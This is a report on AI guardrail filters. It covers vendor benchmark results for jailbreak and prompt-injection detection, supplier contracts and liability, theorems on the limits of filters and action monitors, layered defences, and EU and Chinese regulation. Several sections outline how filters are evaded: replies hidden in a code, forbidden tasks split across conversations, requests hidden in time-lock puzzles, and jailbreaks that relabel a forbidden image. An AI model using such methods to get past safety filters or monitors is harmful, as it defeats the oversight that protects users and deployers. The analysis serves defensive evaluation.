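Models such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard are free to download, but the bank would have to provide the hardware and the staff to adapt, test and update them. Free toolkits can also stop being maintained. Rebuff, one of the tools Palit and Woods tried, had not been updated for about seven months and relied on outdated code. It also required paid subscriptions to two other services.

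### From a policy to a working filter

A bank that buys a guardrail product first has to decide what its chatbot may say. Ready-made categories such as violence do little to stop a chatbot from recommending shares, so the bank has to write its own rule against that. To catch a wrong overdraft rate, the bank needs a different check, which compares the chatbot's reply with documents the bank supplies.

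The buyer then chooses a threshold, whose labels can mislead. According to Unit 42, "low" is the strictest setting on many platforms because it means a low tolerance for risk. On Microsoft's platform, customers must ask the company for approval to modify the built-in guardrails.

The strictest setting also blocks different amounts on different platforms. Unit 42, which belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells its own AI security products, tested three platforms with the same language model behind each. It set every safety filter to its maximum and tried 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. One platform's request filter blocked 91% of the jailbreaks and 0.6% of the harmless prompts. The second platform's filter blocked 92% of the jailbreaks but also 13.1% of the harmless prompts, most of them mathematics questions. The third blocked only 53% of the jailbreaks but almost no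 harmless prompts. If the bank's customers sent 10,000 harmless messages a day and the same rates applied, the first platform would block 60 of them and the second 1,310. Unit 42 did not name the platforms, so the bank can't use these results to choose between them.

The bank therefore has to run its own tests, preferably on real customer messages. Microsoft advises all customers to do so, and says it has not evaluated the models that other developers offer through its platform. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, requires appropriate testing and human oversight when customers use its AI services for consequential decisions, including lending and financial advice.

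When connecting the filter to the chatbot, the bank has to decide whether the chatbot should keep answering if the filter stops responding. The bank may also be able to show a reply before the filter has finished checking it, which saves time but risks showing a forbidden answer.

After launch, the bank needs to repeat its tests whenever the filter or the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim's experiments showed that a model update can disrupt a filter even when the filter itself hasn't changed.

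### What Palit and Woods could test

Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, searched for guardrail products in the summer of 2024 and found 13, nine closed source and four open source. Suppliers of all 13 claimed that their products defend against prompt injection, 12 against leaks of personal data, and 11 against jailbreaks. Only four claimed that their product could explain its decisions, which a bank would want when a customer complains about a blocked message. Some closed products had so little technical documentation that the researchers had to rely on press releases.

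The researchers could test only seven products, mainly because owners of closed products did not take part. They tested the four open-source tools and three closed products: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. For comparison, they also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a general model, to classify the prompts.

Their benchmark has 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless, written for four imaginary applications, including a personal finance chatbot with access to users' banking details. The researchers ran each prompt first on its own and then with the application's standing instructions in front of it.

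| System | Attacks caught, prompt alone | Attacks caught, with instructions | Harmless prompts flagged, prompt alone | Harmless prompts flagged, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 70.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 56.2% | 12.3% | 36.3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 48.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.9% | 98.9% | 43.8% | 85.9% |

Adding the instructions to the same user messages nearly tripled LLM Guard's false positive rate. A bank that tests a filter only on customers' messages could get very different results in live use if it also sends the filter the instructions.

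The study also shows how a single score can mislead. GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest overall accuracy on the prompts alone, at 84.8%. But three-quarters of the prompts were malicious, so a filter that blocked everything, though useless to the bank, would have scored 75.8%, well above Lakera Guard's 60.8%.

Speed varied even more than accuracy. Lakera Guard took less than a tenth of a second per prompt, LLM Guard about 1.6 seconds and Rebuff 29 seconds. With the instructions added, Rebuff took several minutes, and the researchers had to abandon the test.

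Palit and Woods judged Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best overall. That ranking is now old, and they acknowledge that their attacks, which used researchers' methods, may not resemble those of real criminals. Their recommendations are less dated. They ask closed suppliers to be more open and developers to build filters that take better account of context. They also call for more engagement with open-source tools, greater awareness among users, and performance measures that reflect real use. They suggest that testing every product would require a larger budget or an organisation with the standing to bring suppliers together, such as MITRE, which already evaluates other security products.

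Contracts can allow such tests. The AWS service terms (2026) let customers test AWS services and publish the results if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test. In return, AWS may test the customer's products and publish those results.

### A supplier's test of its own product

Because independent tests cover so few products, buyers will often see comparisons that suppliers ran themselves. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with filters from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, catching 96.5% of harmful inputs and allowing 90.4% of harmless ones.

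In the second result, DKnownAI Guard leads AWS's filter by one prompt, having correctly allowed 150 of the 166 harmless prompts against 149. Its lead over Lakera Guard in detection is also small, at 822 of 852 harmful prompts against 812.

The results are so close that the company's own decisions could easily have changed them. It took the prompts from collections whose creators had labelled every prompt harmful, then decided itself which ones were actually harmless. It also decided what counted as a block by a rival's product. For Microsoft's filter, any severity score above zero counted, while Lakera Guard had to be highly confident. A customer might choose stricter or looser settings, which would change both detection and false positives.

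None of this proves that the company favoured its own product. But the harmless prompts were all borderline cases, so the bank can't learn from the test how often any of the four filters would block an ordinary question about a mortgage. The study is a reasonable basis for including DKnownAI Guard in the bank's own trial, but not for buying it.

### Who pays when a filter fails

Suppose an attacker gets past the filter on a bank's chatbot, the chatbot reveals a customer's address, and the customer sues. The bank will want to know what the filter's supplier promised.

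AWS offers its guardrails through a platform called Bedrock. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), customers can claim a credit against future bills if the platform's uptime for the month falls below 99.9%. The credit is 10% of that month's charges, rising to 25% if uptime falls below 99% and 100% if it falls below 95%. Only requests that return a particular error code count against uptime, so the customer gets no credit if a filter answers every request promptly but lets every attack through.

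Microsoft's commitment seems to be similar. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy, Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime for its Azure OpenAI service, but the agreement does not cover the quality of the model's output or the responsiveness of its content filters.

The general contract leaves most of the remaining loss with the bank. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) supplies its services "as is", with no warranty that they will be free of errors. It accepts no liability for lost profits or lost customers, and generally limits its other liability to what the bank paid for the service over the previous 12 months. At $5,000 a month, the bank could recover at most $60,000. The bank must also cover AWS's losses from other people's claims over the bank's use of the service, so if the customer sued both companies, the bank could end up paying for both. A large bank may be able to negotiate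 better terms, and the law in some places may override parts of these standard ones.

Under Microsoft's *For Online Services* terms, customers are likewise responsible for the applications and agents they build. If an error could lead to death or serious injury, customers take on that risk and must cover Microsoft's costs, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. This clause could well apply to a company that built a chatbot for people in crisis.

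The developer of a free model doesn't necessarily bear the loss either. Customers who use Meta's Llama models through Microsoft must protect Meta against claims arising from that use.

Copyright is the main exception. If one of Amazon's own models produces text that infringes copyright, AWS will defend the customer and pay any damages, without the usual limit. It won't do so if the customer failed to turn on the available filters. Microsoft makes a similar commitment. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers whose applications write text to keep the filters for jailbreaks and copied text on, instruct the model not to infringe copyright, and keep a report of their own tests. The commitment does not apply if the customer displays text before the filter has finished and the filter then flags it as copied.

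So suppliers are willing to bear a loss when a filter fails, at least for one kind of harm and on conditions they set. AWS's standard terms give the bank no comparable cover for a leaked address or bad financial advice.

Buyers have to keep checking even the copyright cover. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that in June 2026 Microsoft rewrote its terms for AI services for the third month running. One of the unannounced changes removed the copyright commitment from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. A bank that relied on this commitment would have had to read the new terms to learn that it was gone.

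### Insurance, certificates and standards

Insurance can pay for some of the losses that suppliers leave with the bank. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for legal claims against companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Because such a policy depends on measuring how well the tool worked at first, it is better suited to a filter that deteriorates than to one that was always weak. A bank that relies on an older policy for cyberattacks or professional errors should check whether that policy covers a chatbot's mistakes.

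Certificates are easier to find, but the usual ones do not show how well a filter works. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* list several for Bedrock, which cover the cloud service's security and compliance with common standards. They give a bank some assurance about how AWS looks after its data, but not about how many attacks the filter will miss. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and does not set a detection rate for filters either. European technical standards for AI systems are running late.

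Smoke alarms have a firmer certificate. Under the European standard, a laboratory exposes sample alarms to specified test fires, and each alarm must sound before the smoke reaches a set limit, so buyers don't need to design their own tests. A guardrail standard would need equivalent tests, but smoke is the same in every home, while a request that one deployer forbids may be routine for another. Attackers also change their prompts to get past guardrails, so a certificate based on fixed prompts would soon be out of date.

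Email filters are a closer comparison, because spammers and virus writers also adapt. Microsoft still makes commitments on virus detection, spam and false positives in a service level agreement for its online services, and customers may be eligible for a credit if it misses its targets. Such commitments are easier to make for email filters, because people largely agree on what a virus is and millions of users report spam. But a guardrail supplier could make a narrower promise of the same kind, such as a maximum false positive rate on a sample of the bank's own traffic.

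### The case that the market is maturing

Suppliers can reasonably reply that the market is very young. Palit and Woods found that all nine closed products appeared within about two years. Lakera gave them free access to test its filter. Waibl and colleagues found that by 2026 several filters could recognise plainly harmful requests quickly and cheaply.

Products have also become easier to manage. Since November 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, companies have been able to share guardrails among all their accounts, so a bank with many development teams does not have to rely on each team to set up its own. Both AWS and Microsoft generally promise 12 months' notice before withdrawing an important feature.

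Claims about performance have changed less. When AWS made its guardrails generally available in 2024, it said they could block "up to 85%" of harmful content, the journalist Anirban Ghoshal reported. "Up to" sets no minimum, so a buyer such as a bank can't claim a refund if the filter blocks half as much.

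## What can and cannot be guaranteed

A supplier could replace "up to 85%" with a guaranteed minimum, but for some policies no supplier can truthfully promise 100%. Many of the failures described so far can be fixed. Anthropic could repair the software error that let extra text through after its classifier had flagged a reply, and a bank can retrain a filter whose categories don't match its policy. Other errors would remain however good the engineering. Whether enforcing a policy produces such errors depends largely on how the policy defines what it forbids.

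### When a perfect guard can exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and the model's reply, then blocks the reply or lets it through. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden reply and passes every allowed one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by blocking every reply or by blocking none.

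The theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices. Under that assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly answer whether the policy forbids it.

If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. To prove the converse, suppose that someone already has a perfect guard, and use it to decide the policy:

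1. Take any text.
2. Try prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
3. Give the guard the prompt and the text.
4. If the guard blocks the text, the policy forbids it. Otherwise, the policy allows it.

A perfect guard would therefore provide an algorithm for deciding the policy. If no such algorithm can exist, neither can the guard.

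Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which no algorithm can do. A guard that never lets a forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many allowed ones. The same limits apply to a language model used as a guard, because it is also an algorithm. A guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on at least one text.

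### A banned phrase and a harmful program

Suppose an airline forbids its chatbot from writing "full refund guaranteed". A simple program can check each reply from beginning to end for that phrase. It always finishes, so the policy is decidable and a perfect guard exists. The chatbot can still make the same promise in other words, because the policy forbids only that phrase.

Suppose a company forbids its coding assistant to write any program that would delete customer records. A guard that enforced this rule perfectly would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

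For any program A, we can write a program B that first runs A in isolation, so that nothing A does can affect the records, and then deletes the records if A finishes. B is therefore harmful only if A finishes. A guard that could always determine whether B was harmful could also determine whether A would finish, which Turing proved impossible.

The same argument applies to every policy that depends only on the actions a program would perform, unless the policy forbids all programs or none. But restricting the programs can make the policy decidable. If the assistant may write only programs that finish within a known number of steps, a guard can run each one safely and check what it does.

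Amer and colleagues also show that no guard can block every false statement of ordinary arithmetic and pass every true one, although an algorithm can do this for statements that use only addition. They prove a similar result about harmful messages, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any encoded program exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They warn that this result is not about persuading people. It also can't be used to determine whether a perfect guard against insults is possible until someone defines exactly which texts are insults.

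### Limits of the theorem

Real chatbots stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only a finite number of replies. In principle, a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guard. That list would be enormous, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of exactly 100 tokens. A much shorter program might do the same job. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right guard for every length limit, but they do not claim that a perfect guard for a particular bounded system must need a lot of computing resources.

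The theorem also counts texts without weighting them by how often they occur. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden reply and wrongly blocks an allowed one less than once in a million uses. The same is true for any other rate above zero. A finite set of replies accounts for nearly all use, so the guard can pass the allowed replies in that set and block everything else. It is difficult, however, to find out which replies in the set are allowed.

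A guard can therefore be wrong about infinitely many texts that ordinary users almost never encounter. Amer and colleagues say their results do not show that guardrails are ineffective.

### Coded replies and divided requests

Two years earlier, in *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) had also used undecidability to argue that no filter can reliably judge what programs will do. They acknowledged that this result "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory, so they added an argument that works for replies of limited length.

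Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can put its reply into a code the user describes, that the user can decode it, and that the filter doesn't know the code. They also count a forbidden reply as forbidden when it is in code. Any innocent-looking text could then be a forbidden reply. For example, a weather report could encode instructions for making a weapon, and the filter can't rule this out by reading the report. To be certain of blocking every forbidden reply, the filter would have to block everything.

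This conflicts less than it seems to with the perfect guard for bounded replies, because Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden texts in advance, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode. Glukhov and colleagues also assume that the filter checks only the reply. A filter that checks the request as well, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, may detect the instruction to use a code. They accept that their impossibility result doesn't cover such filters.

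Even if a filter judged every reply correctly, a user could get around it by dividing a forbidden task into harmless parts and asking for each part in a separate conversation, or from a different company's model. No single reply would break the policy. The method helps experts more than novices, because the user has to know how to divide the task and put the answers together. A provider that keeps logs may be able to connect the requests it receives, but not those sent to its competitors.

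Glukhov and colleagues considered only worst cases and left out methods that read a model's internal state. They note that an attacker may not be able to find or use the cases that make a policy undecidable.

### Filters that use less computation than the model

Even where a perfect filter exists in principle, it might take too long to run. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

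In a toy puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The answer is 16. The puzzle-maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the puzzle-maker needs to calculate only 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and require far more squarings. Ball and colleagues assume that nobody without the factors can solve such a puzzle much faster than by doing the squarings one after another, even with many computers working at once.

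They then construct a model and a way of writing prompts for it. Each prompt reads like an innocent one, but its apparently random choices of wording encode a harmful request that can be read only by solving a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

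The proof assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internal state. It also assumes a large variety of innocent prompts and relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The constructed model looks for puzzles and obeys what it finds inside them. Ball and colleagues conceded in an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), that this may be "contrived behavior". They have shown that some models would defeat every filter of this kind, but not that today's models do. One such model is enough to rule out a general guarantee for an outside inspector who must filter any model without looking inside it.

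A separate theorem covers filters that check replies, including those that use more computation than the model. It assumes that judging whether a reply is harmful can take far more computation than the filter has available. Ball and colleagues give an example of harm that is hard to judge, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

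Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes further than the theorems, which concern the worst case for filters outside the model. A provider can also train the model it guards and read its internal state, as Anthropic does with its probe, using little extra compute. The theorems leave open whether such a system is secure, so the evidence has to come from testing.

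### Exact control of named actions

Guarantees are easier to give for an agent's actions. Amer and colleagues prove that an action monitor can perfectly enforce any policy that consists of a list of forbidden actions. No guard can read every possible program and predict whether it will delete customer records, but a monitor can block the deletion when it is the program's next action.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor sees every action and can stop each one before it takes effect, and if the policy names the forbidden actions exactly. It fails if the agent can also delete records through a system command that the monitor doesn't see. It also fails when the policy depends on the content an action delivers. A monitor can block all email perfectly, but blocking only emails that contain harmful instructions requires judging their text, and that judgment can't be guaranteed to be correct.

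*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money to show what can and cannot be guaranteed. The last rule in the table is a separate example from the same paper.

| Rule | What the monitor needs | Exact enforcement before each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer no more than a set amount to any recipient in a day | A running total for each recipient and a trusted clock | Yes |
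| Send nothing after the user withdraws access | A record that the user has withdrawn access | Yes |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | A judgement about whether the email contains personal data | Only if that judgement is always right |
| Eventually follow every payment with a confirmation | Knowledge of what the agent will do later | No |

The payment rule fails because the monitor has to allow or block the payment before it's clear whether a confirmation will follow. The monitor can't undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have complied.

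For the personal-data rule, a supplier can offer a statistical guarantee instead. It tests the judge on a sample of violations and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. Ray explains that this works only if later violations resemble the sample, and an attacker can break that assumption by rewriting the email. Meeting the limit may also require a threshold so strict that the monitor blocks everything. Error rates measured on recordings of an unguarded agent may not hold once the monitor is running, because a blocked agent may try something else.

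Even perfect enforcement guarantees only that the system follows the rule as written. For example, a system that never exceeds a daily payment limit of $500 can still pay a fraudster $499 every day.

### One successful attack a day

Where exact enforcement isn't possible, a supplier can promise only an error rate, which is also what Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to ask for. A rate that sounds very low can still allow regular failures in a large service. Suppose people use a service 100 million times a day, one use in a million is hostile, and 1% of hostile uses succeed:

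100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 1

If a guardrail checked 100 million uses a day, of which 100 were hostile, and its only mistake was to let an average of one hostile use a day succeed, it would be right in 99.999999% of cases. That single failure could still do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon.

Amer and colleagues express the same point as a lower limit on the expected loss from each use:

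expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

where α is the probability that the use is hostile, σ is the probability that a hostile use succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss that a success would cause. A guardrail's performance for ordinary users doesn't appear in the formula. The limit also applies to decidable policies if the guardrail enforcing them is imperfect.

The provider would have to lower the success rate from 1% to about 0.003% to reduce successful attacks from one a day to one a year. A tester would need to see about 110,000 realistic attacks all fail to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, assuming the attempts were independent. A new attack method could make that result out of date the following week.

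### When a second layer helps

Guardrails are imperfect, so providers often use several, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines it as having multiple protections, so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. A second layer helps only to the extent that it catches what the first misses.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, they both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, they still miss 10% together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

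joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With two 10% miss rates, this becomes 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. In the service with one successful attack a day, adding an independent filter that misses 10% would reduce successes to one every ten days. A filter that missed the same attacks would change nothing.

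*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, or 29 actions. The correlation between their failures was about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

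A set of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better as a second layer. By itself, it missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge. Together, the patterns and one of the judges missed 1.3%, or seven actions, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. Seven joint failures were too few for Yang to establish that the layers were independent. The patterns also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an unfamiliar set, mostly concerning cloud services and software infrastructure, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

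A layer's score is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but caught nothing that three judges working together had missed. Scores also depend on how the tester counts cases that a layer sends to a person for review. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if these cases counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure applies only if someone reviews those cases in time.

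Each layer also produces false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of allowed requests, together they block between 5% and 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the layers they tested, on older open models, did not fail independently. They note that correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second layer but needn't remove it. They also warn against attacking each layer separately and using the results to predict how strong the complete system is. A prompt that gets past one filter may be easy for another to catch, so the combination can be stronger than the separate results suggest. But an attacker will look for a prompt that gets past every layer, and a tester has to do the same.

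## What the law already asks of guardrails

Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to ask for an error rate instead of a perfect guard. A Chinese standard does this and also sets the number of test questions. European law mostly requires safeguards that match the state of the art, while California and New York require companies to adopt safety protocols and, in most cases, publish them. Because these requirements differ, evidence that satisfies one regulator may be of little use to another.

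### The European ban on fake intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned systems that produce realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The ban applies, for example, to a chatbot that undresses a colleague in a photograph a user uploads. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new article, which requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

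A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system whose purpose is to make such material. The ban can also apply to an ordinary chatbot. According to the law firm Cooley, it does so if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse. Providers therefore need evidence that their guardrails work, even if they never intended their chatbots to undress anyone.

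The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explains the phrase in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that comes before a law's binding articles. The recital lists most of the guardrails described so far, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. It also includes a way for people to report forbidden material so that the provider can act. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material.

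A provider has to meet both conditions, so using the best filter on the market might not be enough if it still let many of these images through. The recital does not specify an acceptable failure rate. "Sufficiently reduce" is a more realistic aim than "reliably prevent", which the same recital uses elsewhere, because any filter that judges images will make some mistakes.

Providers also have to plan for jailbreaks. Under the recital, they have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Getting past a filter by calling a picture a medical illustration involves no modification. Retraining a downloaded model does modify it, but the recital doesn't specify how much retraining is significant. This matters for open models because further training can quickly remove their safeguards.

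When users report a successful attack, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model. A company that has published its model's weights can't recall them, so the law can require less of it than of a company that hosts its model.

The ban is more precise than most content policies. The recital lists the body parts it covers and excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and nudes of people nobody could identify. Increasing the contrast of an existing intimate photograph is allowed, but exposing more of the body is not. Virtual try-on apps and medical simulations remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person has consented, and doctors can treat a patient who is unable to consent. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had welcomed the planned ban but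 asked lawmakers to make sure it spared legitimate uses.

Even with a precise policy, a classifier can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. A general-purpose chatbot can avoid the problem by refusing to make any realistic nude of a real person. A system meant to make intimate images needs a separate, reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

Deployers have a lighter duty. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A photography studio that retouches portraits with a poorly guarded image editor doesn't break the ban if the editor produces a nude by accident.

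Red-teaming raises a separate legal problem, because testing whether a system will generate child abuse material may produce that material. The regulation allows for legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a test that is lawful in one EU country may be unlawful in another.

### Guidance and first enforcement

When the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on it. The public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore have to comply before there is final guidance on which safeguards are adequate, and Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

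The final guidelines may not settle hard cases either. The Commission issued guidelines on the Act's earlier bans in 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding and stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals, such as someone whose picture a chatbot has altered, can complain to these authorities or go directly to court.

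On the first day, the Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement. But a clearer definition of adequate safeguards won't help with websites built to make these images, because they are breaking the ban on purpose, and authorities will have to shut them down or block access to them.

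### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act does not specify which guardrails to use or how often they may fail.

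A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and evaluations that are at least state of the art. The requirement therefore becomes stricter as defences improve. Comparisons between providers, such as the one by Timm and colleagues, could also become legally important, because a regulator could argue that a provider has fallen behind the state of the art if it neglects methods its competitors have already made public.

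Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written to support a law, has a stronger effect because the law presumes that a company following it has met the matching duty. The code carries no such presumption, so a signatory may still have to defend its choice of safeguards.

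The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It also supervises most systems built by the same company as their underlying model, as ChatGPT was by OpenAI. For these systems, it can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines.

A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model will usually answer to a national authority instead. If the chatbot fails, one regulator may therefore be responsible for the model and another for the filter and instructions the bank added.

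### High-risk systems and missing standards

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, education and credit. The duties address several problems that guardrails are meant to reduce, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

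The main reason was that the technical standards were late. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act sets the outcomes a company must achieve and leaves the methods to standards. Without those standards, the provider of a recruitment tool would have to show that its system was robust but would have no agreed test for it. National authorities and the bodies that assess high-risk systems were not ready either.

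Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells a recruitment tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason to leave an old design unchanged. If the tool is built on another company's language model, authorities may have to decide whether an update to that model, which can disrupt a filter, is a significant change to the tool's design.

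Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale, which could produce some of the missing evidence on failures in real use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring, including an optional template.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Under European data protection law, an employer generally can't process data on applicants' ethnicity without a specific legal basis, even to audit a hiring tool for bias. The AI Act originally gave such a basis only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

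According to Cooley, lawmakers restored the rule that processing sensitive data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, after the Commission had proposed a looser test. An employer that can find the bias with anonymous or synthetic data must use that instead. For example, it could run the name-swapping test that Gao and colleagues used, which needs no data about real applicants. An employer auditing real decisions has a stronger case for using sensitive data.

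The new rule removes one obstacle to auditing but does not require audits. It also does not provide the data, so an employer may still have to ask applicants for their ethnicity, and many may decline to answer.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states apply through national law, treats software as a product. From 9 December 2026, people harmed by newly released software will be able to claim compensation under the directive. The software's maker can be liable for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property or data, even if it wasn't careless.

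Suppose Leo, the teenager in the earlier example, is harmed after a chatbot encourages him to hurt himself. His family would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

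The company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the company still controlled it. Showing that the company itself didn't know is not enough. This defence would be difficult to use for a weakness that researchers have already described. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, so it could hardly argue later that nobody could have discovered this weakness.

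The defence covers only defects that nobody could have found, so it would not cover a known weakness such as prompt injection, even though nobody can fully prevent it. A claimant would still have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that a well-designed agent was safe enough despite some remaining risk.

Other harms are left to other laws. Under the directive, a rejected job applicant can't claim for discrimination alone, and a bank customer can't claim merely because a chatbot revealed her address.

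### China's numerical tests

China's rules are much more specific. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern breaches of "socialist core values", from inciting terrorism to harming the national image.
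- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

The list combines harms that many countries regulate with political restrictions that many do not impose. It also includes open-ended entries, such as "other types of discriminatory content", so providers have to write their own rules for recognising each risk.

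The checks start with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must examine a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks. The provider must then repeat the check on the collected data and filter all remaining data before training.

An appendix describes how to test the result.

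| What the test covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
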